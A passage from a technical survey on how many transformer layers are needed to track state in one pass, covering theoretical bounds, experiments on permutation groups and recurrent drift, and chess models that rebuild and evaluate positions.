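The task is a chain of look-ups. The prompt contains *L* tables in reverse order of use, then a starting entry, then a list of codes. Looking up the starting entry in table 1 gives a result. That result and the first code select an entry in table 2, the new result and the second code select an entry in table 3, and so on. In symbols, *i*₁ = *z*₁(*i*₀) and *i*ₗ₊₁ = *z*ₗ₊₁(*w*ₗ, *i*ₗ), where the *z*s are the tables and the *w*s are the codes.

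A transformer with *L* + 1 layers can do this easily. Its last position fetches the starting entry in the first layer, uses table 1 in the second layer, table 2 in the third, and reaches the last table in the last layer. The width it needs grows only as a power of log *n*. With *L* layers, one look-up too few, the width has to grow as a power of *n* itself. More exactly, Chen and colleagues prove that an *L*-layer transformer fails if

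*H* × *d* × *p* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)),

where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the count of numbers each head handles and *p* the number of bits in each.

The codes matter because they come last. Today's language models are decoders, in which each position reads only what precedes it, so the positions that hold the tables can't read the codes and can't start combining the tables. If every position could read the whole prompt, the model could combine the tables in a tree, and a number of layers proportional to log *L* would be enough.

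The proof treats each layer as a round of messages among people who each hold one part of the prompt. For each token they hold, a person receives at most 2*Hdp* bits per round from each person with an earlier part. Chen and colleagues show that with so few bits, there are always two versions of the tables that produce the same messages but have different correct answers.

The proof of this bound relies on the fact that decoders can't look ahead. Known results about circuits couldn't have given the bound, because a threshold circuit needs at least on the order of *n*² wires to reproduce one attention layer, while the best lower bounds on wires for constant-depth threshold circuits are only slightly above *n*. Chen and colleagues show that a bound of the same strength for transformers that read in both directions would be a breakthrough in circuit theory.

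The bound is far too weak to constrain models of realistic size. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, *Hdp* is 65,536. Even for a single layer, the theorem then applies only to prompts of at least 2²⁵⁶ tokens, or about 10⁷⁷. An earlier paper, *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), gives a more practical limit for one layer, which can't reliably compose two functions if they have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. Chen and colleagues add a proof that, at any fixed number of layers, removing one can cause an exponential increase in the width needed.

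The theorem doesn't apply to chess, because the effect of a block of moves depends only on the moves in it. A transformer can therefore combine those moves at earlier token positions, without needing the end of the list.

### How many layers a finite game needs

Most of these limits concern inputs of unlimited length, but real games end and models have a maximum input length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) work out how many layers are enough for a given length. Their result covers regular languages, which are the yes-or-no questions that a machine with a fixed number of states can answer by reading its input once. An example from chess on an ordinary board is "Is there a bishop on c4 after the last move?"

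The layers carry out the tree of merges. In each round, half of the positions still taking part fetch a neighbour's merged update and combine it with their own. Four layers are enough for a round, so a list of *n* updates takes

4⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Doubling the length of the list costs four more layers.

The earlier logarithmic-depth network of Liu, Ash and colleagues needed different weights for each input length and left out some standard parts of a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal also give a version that repeats one block of eight layers, so the same weights work for any length if the block repeats enough times. For an input of length *n*, this version needs 8⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 9 layers.

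They then trained ordinary transformers to track the even permutations of five objects, the group A5. For each network, they recorded the longest list of updates on which it was at least 95% accurate, keeping the best of several training runs. The number of layers needed for a list of *n* updates fits the line 4.8 log₂ *n* − 15.8.

| Number of updates | Layers in the proof, all different | Layers in the proof, repeated block | Layers from the trained networks |
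|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 33 | 65 | about 15 |
| 10,000 | 61 | 121 | about 48 |

The last figure in the bottom row is an extrapolation. The deepest networks had 24 layers, which corresponds to about 310 updates on the fitted line, and no test list was longer than 1,024.

Making the networks wider helped far less. With six layers, each doubling of the width let a network follow about seven more updates. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about 120,000 to follow 80 updates. The widest network in the experiment had a width of 1,024.

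According to the paper's introduction, 32 layers are enough for strings of length 107, and 80 layers are enough for length 440,000. The paper's formula instead gives lengths of 64 and 262,144. By that formula, a 32-layer model has one layer too few for an 80-ply game.

These numbers are only a rough guide for chess. Merging two lists of 64 squares takes more work than multiplying two permutations of five objects, so each round may take more layers, and en passant requires a second scan. But a model can often trace a piece through its own few moves without merging all the lists.

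Logarithmic depth also makes some harder problems solvable. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 18 layers can decide whether a route exists between two points in a network of *n* points, even if some links run only one way. For 80 points that is 32 layers, but the prompt needs 512,000 blank tokens as working space. Using much less depth may be hard. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to computers that exchange messages in rounds. It notes that when each computer has limited memory, every known method for connectivity in sparse networks seems to need a number of rounds proportional to log *n*.

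In an October 2025 blog post, *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits*, Lance Fortnow describes TC0, a class of constant-depth circuits, as a rough theoretical model of neural networks. A reader objected that each new frontier model seems to have more layers than the last. Fortnow replied that asymptotic results are hard to match with real systems, and that networks seemed to be getting shallower and wider because that makes them easier to train in parallel, although "shallow" still meant hundreds of layers.

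The objection is largely right for tracking a chess game. A model with a hundred layers has more than the 85 the formula requires for a million updates, so the TC0 result gives no reason to expect it to lose track of an 80-ply game. Merrill and Sabharwal cautioned in 2022 that transformers might solve such problems easily when inputs are short. Fortnow also warns against treating constant depth as a sign of weakness. If a new circuit can be chosen freely for each input length, much as a new model is trained for each generation, no one knows how to prove that constant-depth threshold circuits fail, even on problems that take exponential time.

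The objection is weaker for chains whose steps don't merge into short descriptions, such as Rule 110 or the spreadsheet. Unless NC = P, the number of layers they need grows faster than any fixed power of log *n*, so a hundred layers are enough only for much shorter inputs. Even for chess, the formula shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. A model that has to name the better side in one pass also needs some of its layers to judge the position after rebuilding it.

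## What small trained models learn when they must track a state

Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on examples. This may lead to a different solution from the one in a proof, or to none at all. Researchers study what networks learn by training small ones on artificial tasks, such as random lists of swaps, where a network can't rely on familiar patterns. In most of these experiments the network has to give the state after every update, so a list of 100 updates provides 100 training answers.

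### Shortcuts that fail on longer lists

Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 19 systems, including the light switch, the corridor and the permutations of five objects. The networks had between one and 16 layers, and every list had 100 updates. Training used at most a million lists, and the light switch alone has 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, so memorising them couldn't work. For every system, the best network from 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new random lists of the same length. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued. Systems in which the order of updates matters needed deeper networks.

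Sixteen layers are too few to replay 100 updates one at a time, so these networks must use shortcuts. In a network trained on the corridor, some attention heads averaged all the steps so far, and others found the last time the walker was at a wall. The depth-two solution uses both of these operations, although Liu, Ash and colleagues don't claim that the network combines them in the same way.

The shortcuts failed on unfamiliar lists. For the light switch, each update in the training lists had a 50% chance of being a flip. Accuracy fell when the test lists had a different proportion of flips, and the errors depended on how many flips a list contained. Fewer than one in a million lists generated the way the training lists were would have 75 or more flips. A network that adds up the flips and then converts the total to "odd" or "even" has to learn the conversion for each total, and examples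 with 50 or 51 flips don't teach it what to do with 90.

Accuracy also dropped sharply on lists longer than those in training. One possible cause is that the later position numbers never appeared in training. Shifting the positions at random during training removed that problem and improved accuracy, but didn't fully restore it. An LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network, had perfect accuracy in all these tests. It keeps a running vector and applies the same small network to it at every update, so a longer list only adds repetitions of a step it has already learned.

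Recurrent networks could also learn from less information. When the training data revealed the arrangement of five objects only at random points in the list, transformers could fail as those points became rarer, but the LSTM did not. Transformers did better when the data gave a partial answer at every step. The best one still reached 99.6% accuracy when each answer gave the position of only one object.

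### Three groups with sixty elements

Merrill and colleagues compared three groups of the same size, so that only the structure of the updates could make one harder to track than another. Z60 works like the minute hand of a clock, which each update moves forward by up to 59 minutes. A4 × Z5 combines the 12 even permutations of four balls with a separate five-position dial. A5 is the group of even permutations of five balls. Constant-depth threshold circuits can track the first two, while tracking A5 is NC1-complete.

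The training data always included all 3,600 pairs of elements, so every network saw the complete multiplication table. For each list length, the researchers looked for the fewest layers a network needed to get more than 90% of the test lists entirely right. With 20 updates, that requires about 99.5% accuracy per update if errors are independent.

A simple recurrent network needed only one layer for every group and length. So did IDS4, a version of the state-space model S4 in which each update can mix the entries of the running vector. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the lists grew, both for A5 and for A4 × Z5. The lists had only about 5 to 20 updates, and the layer counts ranged from one to four. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers needed at least as many layers as S4 and Mamba, and often more.

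The theory predicts the result for A5 but not the one for A4 × Z5. If the architecture can do everything in TC0, a fixed number of layers should be able to track A4 × Z5. Merrill and colleagues offer two explanations. TC0 is only an upper limit on what these architectures can compute, so they may be unable to track A4 × Z5 at fixed depth. Alternatively, suitable weights may exist but be hard to find by training.

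For transformers, the first explanation conflicts with the proof by Liu, Ash and colleagues that constant depth is enough for any solvable group, but their construction may need more than four layers. Merging 20 updates in a tree takes only five rounds, so lists this short are not enough to tell whether the number of layers would level off for longer lists.

### Two mechanisms inside permutation-tracking models

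Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside trained transformers to find out which method they use. They generated a million lists of 100 permutations each, for three objects and for five. In most of their experiments, they took Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further to give the arrangement of the objects after every permutation.

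Their main test changes the first permutation in a list, which changes the final answer. While the network processes the altered list, the researchers replace its vectors at the first *t* positions of one layer with those from its run on the original list. If the original answer returns, the restored positions held the information about the first permutation that the network still needed.

A network that replayed the list one permutation per layer would carry this information one position further with each layer. If it worked as a tree instead, the number of positions to restore should double with each round. Li and colleagues found this doubling with both three and five objects. They found no evidence of step-by-step replay, or of a complete constant-depth solution for three objects.

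Some networks worked out the parity of the final arrangement in their early layers and used a tree for the rest. Parity is whether the arrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps to reach, and finding it only requires counting the odd permutations in the list, as with the light switch. Knowing the parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, which is three of the six for three objects and 60 of the 120 for five.

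Li and colleagues distinguished the two mechanisms in several ways:

| Test | Tree only | Parity first, then a tree |
|---|---|---|
| Restore early positions in the middle layers | No separate treatment of parity | The answer can be right except for its parity |
| Read the parity from the internal vectors with a linear classifier | Not possible before the last layer | Possible from early layers onwards |
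| Inspect attention in the early layers | No heads that pick out odd permutations | Some heads attend mainly to odd permutations |
| Follow accuracy during training | Parity and arrangement improve together | Parity improves first |
| Test longer lists | Parity and arrangement fail at the same length | The arrangement fails before the parity |

The first two tests always agreed on a network's type. Li and colleagues point out that a network using one of these methods must show the corresponding signs, but that the signs don't prove it follows the method exactly.

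Networks that used only a tree learned faster and usually handled longer lists better. Both types still lost accuracy steeply once lists were slightly longer than roughly the length they had trained on. One possible reason is that seven rounds of merging cover up to 128 updates, so a list longer than that needs an eighth round, which training on 100 updates never required.

Which mechanism a model learned depended partly on chance, since changing only the order of the training data could change the result. Model size mattered little. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms, while Pythia models usually learned the tree if they had first been trained on text and the parity method if they had not. Li and colleagues could also influence which mechanism a model learned. Models trained first to predict parity went on to learn the parity method. Models trained first on artificial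 documents in which certain permutations tended to occur together always learned the tree, but documents with the permutations in random order had no such effect.

For three objects, once a network has computed the parity, it could compute the rest of the state at constant depth, but these networks used a tree instead. If training also tends to produce trees for A4 × Z5, that would explain why transformers needed more layers for longer lists even though a fixed-depth solution exists.

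### Solutions that exist but training misses

What a state-space model can track depends on which numbers its updates can multiply by. Mamba multiplies each entry of its running vector by a number between 0 and 1, so it can't multiply by −1, which would make an entry alternate between two values like a light switch. Yash Sarrof, Yana Veitsman and Michael Hahn proved in 2024 that, with fixed precision, Mamba can't track whether a light switch is on or off over lists of every length. A4 × Z5 contains double swaps, which undo themselves when repeated, as flips do, so Mamba can't track that group at every length either. The first of Merrill and colleagues' explanations is therefore right for Mamba.

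Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, study models that multiply by complex numbers instead. Multiplying by a complex number can rotate a point on a circle, which suits tracking a clock. They prove that *k* layers can track a group at every length with fixed precision exactly when the group splits into *k* stages, within each of which order doesn't matter. One layer is enough for a clock and two for three balls or A4, but no number of layers is enough for A5. Unlike the argument from TC0, this proof doesn't depend on a conjecture.

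Any rearrangement of three balls consists of an optional fixed swap followed by a rotation of zero, one or two places. In the solution, the first layer stores 1 or −1 and changes the sign with each swap. The second layer stores a point on a circle and turns it by 120 degrees for each place of rotation. The sign in the first layer determines the direction of the turn, as with the toy car.

Shakerinava and colleagues tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained each network on lists that grew gradually from two updates to 60, and measured the longest list of at least 100 updates on which it was more than 90% accurate. For each model and task, they kept the best result from 81 combinations of settings and random seeds. AUSSM, a model whose updates rotate complex numbers, followed a six-hour clock for 940 updates with one layer. With two layers, it failed on three balls and A4,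 even though it can represent exact solutions for both.

When Shakerinava and colleagues started AUSSM close to the known solution for three balls, training succeeded, and the network handled lists at least four times as long as those it had trained on. This supports the second explanation, that suitable weights exist but ordinary training doesn't reach them. Transformers may have a harder version of the problem. Shakerinava and colleagues cite Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin, who found that transformers' solutions can be isolated points in the space of possible weights.

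Extra layers did help in one case. A version of Mamba that allows negative multipliers failed to track a light switch combined with a four-hour clock when it had one layer, but tracked both for 360 updates when it had two. A four-hour clock is equivalent to two switches, where the first sometimes flips the second, so the second layer could track the second switch.

A one-layer recurrent network reached 1,000 updates, the longest length tested, on both three balls and A4, but failed on A5. Merrill and colleagues' recurrent network had succeeded on A5, but on lists of up to about 20 updates and without having to go far beyond its training length. The algebra of A5 probably isn't the whole reason the one-layer network failed, because it also failed on the minute hand, which is easy in theory. A5 and the minute hand's group both have 60 elements, and Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that this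 size made the minute hand difficult.

### Why recurrent trackers drift

In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove that state-space models can't remove the small errors that matter most in a running vector. The reason is easiest to see when the vector is a single number *h*, with *c*₁ representing one state and *c*₂ another.

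Some lists of updates leave every state unchanged, such as the same swap done twice. For a given list, a state-space layer's updates combine into a single function *ah* + *b*. If the layer tracks both states exactly, then over such a list

*ac*₁ + *b* = *c*₁ and *ac*₂ + *b* = *c*₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *a*(*c*₁ − *c*₂) = *c*₁ − *c*₂, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. If *h* starts slightly off, at *c*₁ + 0.01, it stays there. In longer vectors, an error in any direction that separates two states also stays unchanged. The layer can't move the vector back towards *c*₁ without moving *c*₂ as well.

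A nonlinear update can pull the vector towards the nearest state. It can leave *c*₁ and *c*₂ unchanged while having a slope of less than 1 around each, so that small errors near them shrink.

Without such a correction, errors from slightly wrong weights accumulate. If two states are 1 apart and each update adds an error of 0.005 in the same direction, the running value will be halfway to the wrong state after 100 updates. A network can therefore make no mistakes on its training lists and still fail on longer ones, even though its architecture can represent the right rule.

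Chung and colleagues trained 13 kinds of recurrent network on lists of up to 60 updates and tested them on lists of up to 1,000. The table gives some of their results for two-layer networks. Each number is the longest list length at which the best network was at least 90% accurate.

| Network | Kind of update | Light switch | Six-hour clock | Three balls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Positive multipliers | 60 | 60 | Failed in training |
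| Mamba-3 | Complex multipliers | 300 | 100 | 60 |
| Negative Mamba | Positive or negative multipliers | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Matrices that mix entries | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Token-gated recurrent network | Mixing matrix, with gates that depend only on the input | 700 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Simple recurrent network | Nonlinear function at every step | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The theorem applies to the first five networks but not to the last. The light switch is a weak test because each flip can reverse the direction of an error, so the error doesn't necessarily grow. The token-gated network tracked three balls for 1,000 updates, which shows that drift can sometimes be slow enough not to matter at the lengths tested. The results here are the best from a search over settings and random seeds, so they don't show how reliably training succeeds. Negative Mamba tracked three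 balls for 200 updates here but failed in Shakerinava and colleagues' similar experiment.

A more direct test added random noise to the running vector after 20 updates. In the nonlinear networks, the error shrank by several orders of magnitude within tens of updates. The error also shrank in the three versions of Mamba, but only because their multipliers shrink everything in the vector, including the differences between states. The error grew in the token-gated network.

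Chung and colleagues also measured how widely a network's vectors for the same state spread out, compared with the distance between the two closest states. They recorded the sequence length at which the average spread first reached half that distance. For three balls, this length predicted how long a network would stay accurate, with a correlation of 0.87 between the logarithms of the two lengths. Networks usually failed somewhat later, when the spread was about equal to the full distance.

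The exact nonlinear function mattered little. A one-layer network could follow three balls for 1,000 updates with any of five functions, including taking a maximum or a minimum. Rescaling the whole vector to a standard size was not enough, although it is also nonlinear.

This theory doesn't cover transformers, which have no running vector to drift. It also concerns reversible updates, whereas overwriting a value can erase an error in it. Chung and colleagues leave sequences of board-game moves to future work. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) puts tasks that only write given values in an easier class than tasks in which stored values affect one another. A chess move in source-target notation does some of both, because it overwrites the target square with a copy of the source square. If a model is wrong about which piece is on d3, a move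 from d3 to c4 copies that error to c4.

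## Experiments on rebuilding and judging a chess position in one pass

In source-target notation, an unfinished move can test whether a network has tracked the board. Suppose a network that predicts moves has read d2d4 d7d5 c2c4 e7e6 e2e3 g8f6 and then the square f1. It now has to name a square that the piece on f1 can reach. d3 is a legal answer because a bishop stands on f1. d2 would be legal only for a knight, and g2 is illegal because White's own pawn is there.

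Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues introduced this test in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 games. In some training runs they randomly added the letter of the moving piece, so that they could later enter the letter N and have the network name a square with a knight on it. They tested it after 51 to 100 moves of games it had not seen. The network trained on all 200,000 games always named a square from which a piece of the right type could legally move. Accuracy was lower for networks trained on fewer games, and it also dropped when the network had access to only part of the game. The test leaves out pawns and covers one type of piece at a time, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the network can reconstruct the whole board.

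### Reading a board from a network's internal vectors

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, tested whether the network represents the whole board. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in 16 million games from the chess website Lichess, written in standard notation, which identifies most of the moving pieces. For each square, Karvonen then fitted a linear classifier to predict from the network's internal vector whether the square is empty or which of the twelve kinds of piece it holds.

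The classifiers correctly identified the contents of 99.6% of squares for the 16-layer network and 99.1% for the 8-layer one. When the networks had random weights instead of trained ones, the classifiers still reached about 75%, so guessing from typical positions can account for much of the accuracy. Even at 99.6% per square, all 64 squares would be right only about 77% of the time if mistakes on different squares were independent.

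The smaller network represented the board most accurately by layer 6, but the larger one didn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12. The larger network probably didn't need all those layers, since the smaller one needed only six. Training rewards a correct prediction at the final layer, regardless of how early the network works out the board.

Karvonen also checked that the network uses this board when it chooses moves. In 5,000 positions, Karvonen picked a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the pattern for that piece from the internal vectors, leaving the list of moves unchanged. The share of the network's moves that would be legal on a board without the piece rose from about 41% to 90% to 92%. The edit also blurred the network's record of other pieces, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

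The 16-layer network won about 70% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, but only 17% when the games began with 20 random moves. Karvonen raised the 17% to 43% by adding a vector that represents the difference between games by strong players and games by weak ones. The network had apparently been imitating weak players after a strange opening. Bad play after random moves is therefore poor evidence that the network has lost track of the board, and a test of state tracking should check directly whether the network has the right position.

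### Ten million human games, and random ones

Walker and Lyons ran the largest experiment on tracking a chess position from its moves. Their networks read one token per move and output all 75 labels of the position after every ply. Because the labels come out together, a transformer has to compute them in a single pass, without writing down intermediate steps. A position counts as correct only if every label is right.

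Walker and Lyons used almost 10 million Lichess games from March 2025 for training and 10,000 games from April 2025 as the main test. Another 10,000 games consist of random legal moves. The human games average 69 plies and the random ones 328, so Walker and Lyons also cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones for a fair comparison.

The experiments compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, which carry a running state forward: block-diagonal SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. Each came in four sizes, from one layer of width 128 to six layers of width 512. The table gives the percentage of positions with all 75 labels right.

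| Test | Layers | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 1 | 26.69 | 41.23 | 51.97 | 49.47 |
| | 2 | 74.44 | 96.57 | 98.13 | 99.12 |
| | 4 | 99.86 | 99.85 | 99.94 | 99.93 |
| | 6 | 99.96 | 99.95 | 99.99 | 99.96 |
| Random games of equal length | 1 | 12.38 | 19.44 | 26.47 | 23.68 |
| | 2 | 39.10 | 74.65 | 81.62 | 88.43 |
| | 4 | 92.51 | 94.40 | 97.52 | 98.06 |
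| | 6 | 97.38 | 96.60 | 99.03 | 98.71 |
| Random games at full length | 1 | 2.63 | 4.14 | 5.66 | 5.05 |
| | 2 | 8.58 | 33.16 | 33.31 | 36.15 |
| | 4 | 59.45 | 70.85 | 68.78 | 56.88 |
| | 6 | 72.93 | 73.46 | 81.13 | 61.19 |

On human games, the largest networks got 99.95% to 99.99% of positions right, so their scores barely differed. On random games of the same length, they got 96.60% to 99.03% right. The six-layer transformer's error rate rose from 0.04% on the human games to 2.62% on the random games. It got every position right in 99.6% of the human games and 77% of the random ones.

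A network that applied the rules correctly to every move would do equally well on human and random games. The gap suggests that the networks also rely on what usually happens in human games. For example, a castled king tends to stay near its corner, and a bishop rarely moves back and forth between two squares for no reason. In random games, kings often move into the middle of the board and pieces retrace their steps, so guesses based on these patterns fail. Some of the gap may also arise because aimless moves give a piece a longer history to trace.

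The training data and the random games contain the same 1,968 distinct moves, so unfamiliar moves can't explain the gap. The random games test familiar moves in unfamiliar positions. Memorised openings don't explain the high scores on human games either. If the moves up to each ply of a game count as one list, about 17% of the lists in the human test also occurred in training. With those removed, the largest networks still scored 99.93% to 99.98%.

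### What went wrong in the long games

All the networks did worse on full-length random games. The six-layer Gated DeltaNet fell furthest, from 98.71% to 61.19%, and went from second place to last. Most of its drop came from miscounting moves. The 75 labels include two move counters, and Gated DeltaNet got both right in only 65.92% of positions. It got all 64 squares right in 87.44% of positions, behind Mamba-3 (92.08%) but ahead of SLiCE (84.97%) and the transformer (81.25%).

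The errors appeared suddenly as games grew longer. Gated DeltaNet got the complete position right 87% of the time between plies 160 and 180, but 13% of the time between plies 240 and 260. It still got 98.6% of individual labels right in that later stretch, with about one wrong label per position. Few human games last that long, so the networks had little practice with such high move numbers in training. By ply 500, none of the four networks ever got the complete position right, although each still got more than 93% of the labels right.

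### How much this reveals about depth

The results fit the idea that the transformer needs more layers to follow longer chains. With two layers it did far worse than the recurrent networks on random games of equal length, and with six it did better than SLiCE. But the width grew along with the number of layers, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also tested only one to six layers, far fewer than a large language model has.

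Six layers are also far fewer than the 33 that Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives for following 80 updates. The two figures are compatible because the formula covers every possible list of updates, while a network can often trace a chess piece through its own few moves. Chess moves also contain clues that swaps lack. A move such as g8f6 can only be a knight's, whatever came before it, and a long diagonal move must be a bishop's or a queen's.

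Walker and Lyons kept the data, the output and the training procedure the same for every network, but the parameter counts differ. At the largest size they range from 35 million for Gated DeltaNet to 43 million for Mamba-3. The published intervals reflect the choice of test games but not random variation between training runs, so a difference of a point or less between two architectures could disappear if they were trained again.

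Simplified versions of the recurrent networks generally did worse. On random games of equal length, the simpler versions of SLiCE and Mamba trailed the main ones by 3 to 22 percentage points. The richer version of Gated DeltaNet led the simpler one by about 1 point with one layer, 8 with two and 2 with four, but had no advantage with six.

### Asking general language models for the position

These networks were trained only on chess, and most of them received the correct position after every ply. A general language model must rely on what it learned from text. Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025) tests how well such models convert a game in standard notation into FEN, a line of text that describes a position row by row. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) cites the benchmark as evidence that models fail to rebuild positions over long games.

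Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking World States with Language Models*, gave the same task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, using 10,000 Lichess games cut off after 5 to 50 moves. They scored each answer by playing four random legal moves from the model's position and checking whether the same moves were legal in the true one. Answers passed this check about 60% of the time after 5 moves and about 1.5% of the time after 50. They don't specify whether GPT-4o could work through the game in writing first, and they acknowledge that doing so could change the result substantially. Even without such notes, this isn't a one-pass test, because the model takes many passes to write a line of FEN and can read the rows it has already written.

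Wen and colleagues did allow written steps, and prompted the model to analyse the problem step by step. For some questions, the model had to work out the exact result of playing up to 15 plies from a given starting position. These questions are part of a group on basic rules and board positions, on which GPT-5 scored 97% when it could reason at length. Across the whole benchmark, longer reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 44.0% to 79.3%. The lower score doesn't measure a single pass, because that version could also write an explanation before its answer.

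*ChessArena* (Liu, He et al., 2025) tested play with and without written reasoning. In its "bullet" mode, a model sees the board and must reply with only a move. Nearly all the models played poorly. In "blindfold" mode, a model receives only the moves but can reason before it replies, and o3 and a few others still played competently. None of the 13 models beat Maia-1100, a program designed to play like a human amateur.

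In 2023 Nicholas Carlini found that a version of GPT-3.5 could play chess by continuing a game record in standard notation. *Deep Research Report* (2026), a comparison of chess programs, rates this model at about 1,800, roughly the level of a good club player. The model writes only its next move, so it has to rebuild the board and choose a move within a few passes. Liu, He and colleagues report that later analysis found it relied on memorised patterns. *LLM Chess* (2025) gives the newer model o3 a rating of 758 at its low reasoning setting, even though that test lets models ask for the current board and the legal moves. The two ratings come from games against different opponents, so the exact gap means little. Still, practice on game records may matter more for playing chess than general reasoning ability.

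Results from 2026 are scarce. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (June 2026) describes blindfold games between the Fugu system, three unnamed frontier models and Stockfish limited to a rating of about 2,100. The players receive an opening as a list of moves, and after that only the opponent's latest move. The report shows four selected games and gives no overall win rate. It presents the games as a test of long calculation, so they don't measure what a model can do in one pass.

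### Judging a position without search

Judging a position was harder for GPT-5 than rebuilding it. Wen and colleagues gave models a position and asked them to choose Stockfish's assessment from five options, ranging from four pawns behind to four pawns ahead. Guessing would score 20%. GPT-5 scored 40%, even though it wrote almost 15,000 tokens per question on average.

Networks trained to judge positions do so far better, in a single pass. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Stockfish searched each position from 10 million games for a twentieth of a second and estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion training examples.

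To play, the program gives the network the position and one legal move, and the network estimates the chance of winning after that move. The program repeats this for every legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. A position with 30 legal moves takes 30 passes, but none of them depends on another, so they can all run at once, and the sequential depth is still that of one pass.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only about 2,300. *Deep Research Report* lists Stockfish 17.1 at 3,653, although that rating comes from a different pool of players.

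*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) aims for playing strength instead of imitating a search engine. It gives examples of long-term judgement by a 240-million-parameter network. In one position, the network finds the only move that draws and correctly assesses the result. In another, it pushes a pawn to trap a white rook, but does not play that move if White's pawn on b2 is missing. It also finds Nigel Short's famous plan of walking his king up a crowded board. These are selected examples, but the b2 example shows that the network can respond to a single detail that changes the outcome.

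### Look-ahead between layers

A network could judge a position well by recognising patterns in it or by working through future moves within the pass. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found signs that the network in Leela Chess Zero works through future moves. Leela normally combines this network with search, but they studied the network alone. It is a 15-layer transformer in which each square of the board has its own vector and can attend to every other square.

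The experiments used tactical puzzles with one best line of play. The first test replaced a single square's vector with the vector from a slightly different position and measured how much the network's choice of move changed. Squares that mattered only later in the line had unusually large effects, especially the square where the player's second move would land. Some attention heads also carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones. A simple classifier could predict the player's second move from the network's internal vectors with 92% accuracy before the first move was played.

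A single pass can look ahead because each layer can build on the one below. One layer can represent a promising first move, a later layer the opponent's reply, and another the follow-up. The result of the follow-up then affects the choice of the first move. The evidence comes from puzzles chosen because they require calculation, so it shows that the network looks ahead in some positions but doesn't show that it does so in ordinary ones.

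*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to longer lines of play. The network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and seemed to consider more than one line, but how far ahead it looked varied greatly from position to position.

In some puzzles, a middle layer of Leela favours the right move, but the network outputs a different one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles to find out whether the look-ahead had failed. It concludes that the network still looks ahead, but learned preferences for other moves override the result. A network can therefore give a wrong answer in one pass even when it has enough layers to find the right one.

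### Why good average play doesn't contradict the theory

The result that perfect play in generalised chess takes exponential time applies to the hardest positions on boards of growing size. A rating measures the much easier task of choosing good moves in positions that come up in real games, which doesn't require assessing them exactly. If three moves all keep a winning advantage, a player can choose any of them. A network can misjudge every position that depends on a 20-move combination and still beat most people, because such positions are rare and its opponents misjudge them too.

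Training also moves much of the sequential work earlier. Stockfish evaluated each of the 15 billion examples in Ruoss and colleagues' data for a twentieth of a second, which adds up to about 24 years of processor time. The network learns which features of a position predict the results of those searches and applies them to new positions without repeating the searches. This works as long as similar positions have similar values, and it is least reliable when a small change reverses the result at the end of a long forced line.

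Assuming the usual conjecture, good average performance on permutations of five objects would contradict the theory, because any list of them can be solved by converting it into a random one. No comparable way is known to convert a hard chess position into an ordinary one. A model could therefore play well on average and still fail on the hardest positions, and its average play doesn't show how many layers those positions would need.

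Ruoss and colleagues' network and Leela also have an advantage, because both receive the board and can use every layer to judge it. Karvonen's networks had to rebuild the board from the moves first, and they played much worse. A direct test would be to train networks of different depths on the same games, give some the moves and others the board, and compare how well they judge the positions.

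## How far large language models get without writing steps down

General language models usually write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. Researchers can prevent this and measure what the models still get right. Like the chess networks, the models then have to find each answer in a single pass, but the questions come from many fields.

### Making a model answer at once

The simplest method is to ask for only the answer. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also begins the replies of Anthropic's models with the word "Answer:", so that the next thing the model produces has to be the answer.

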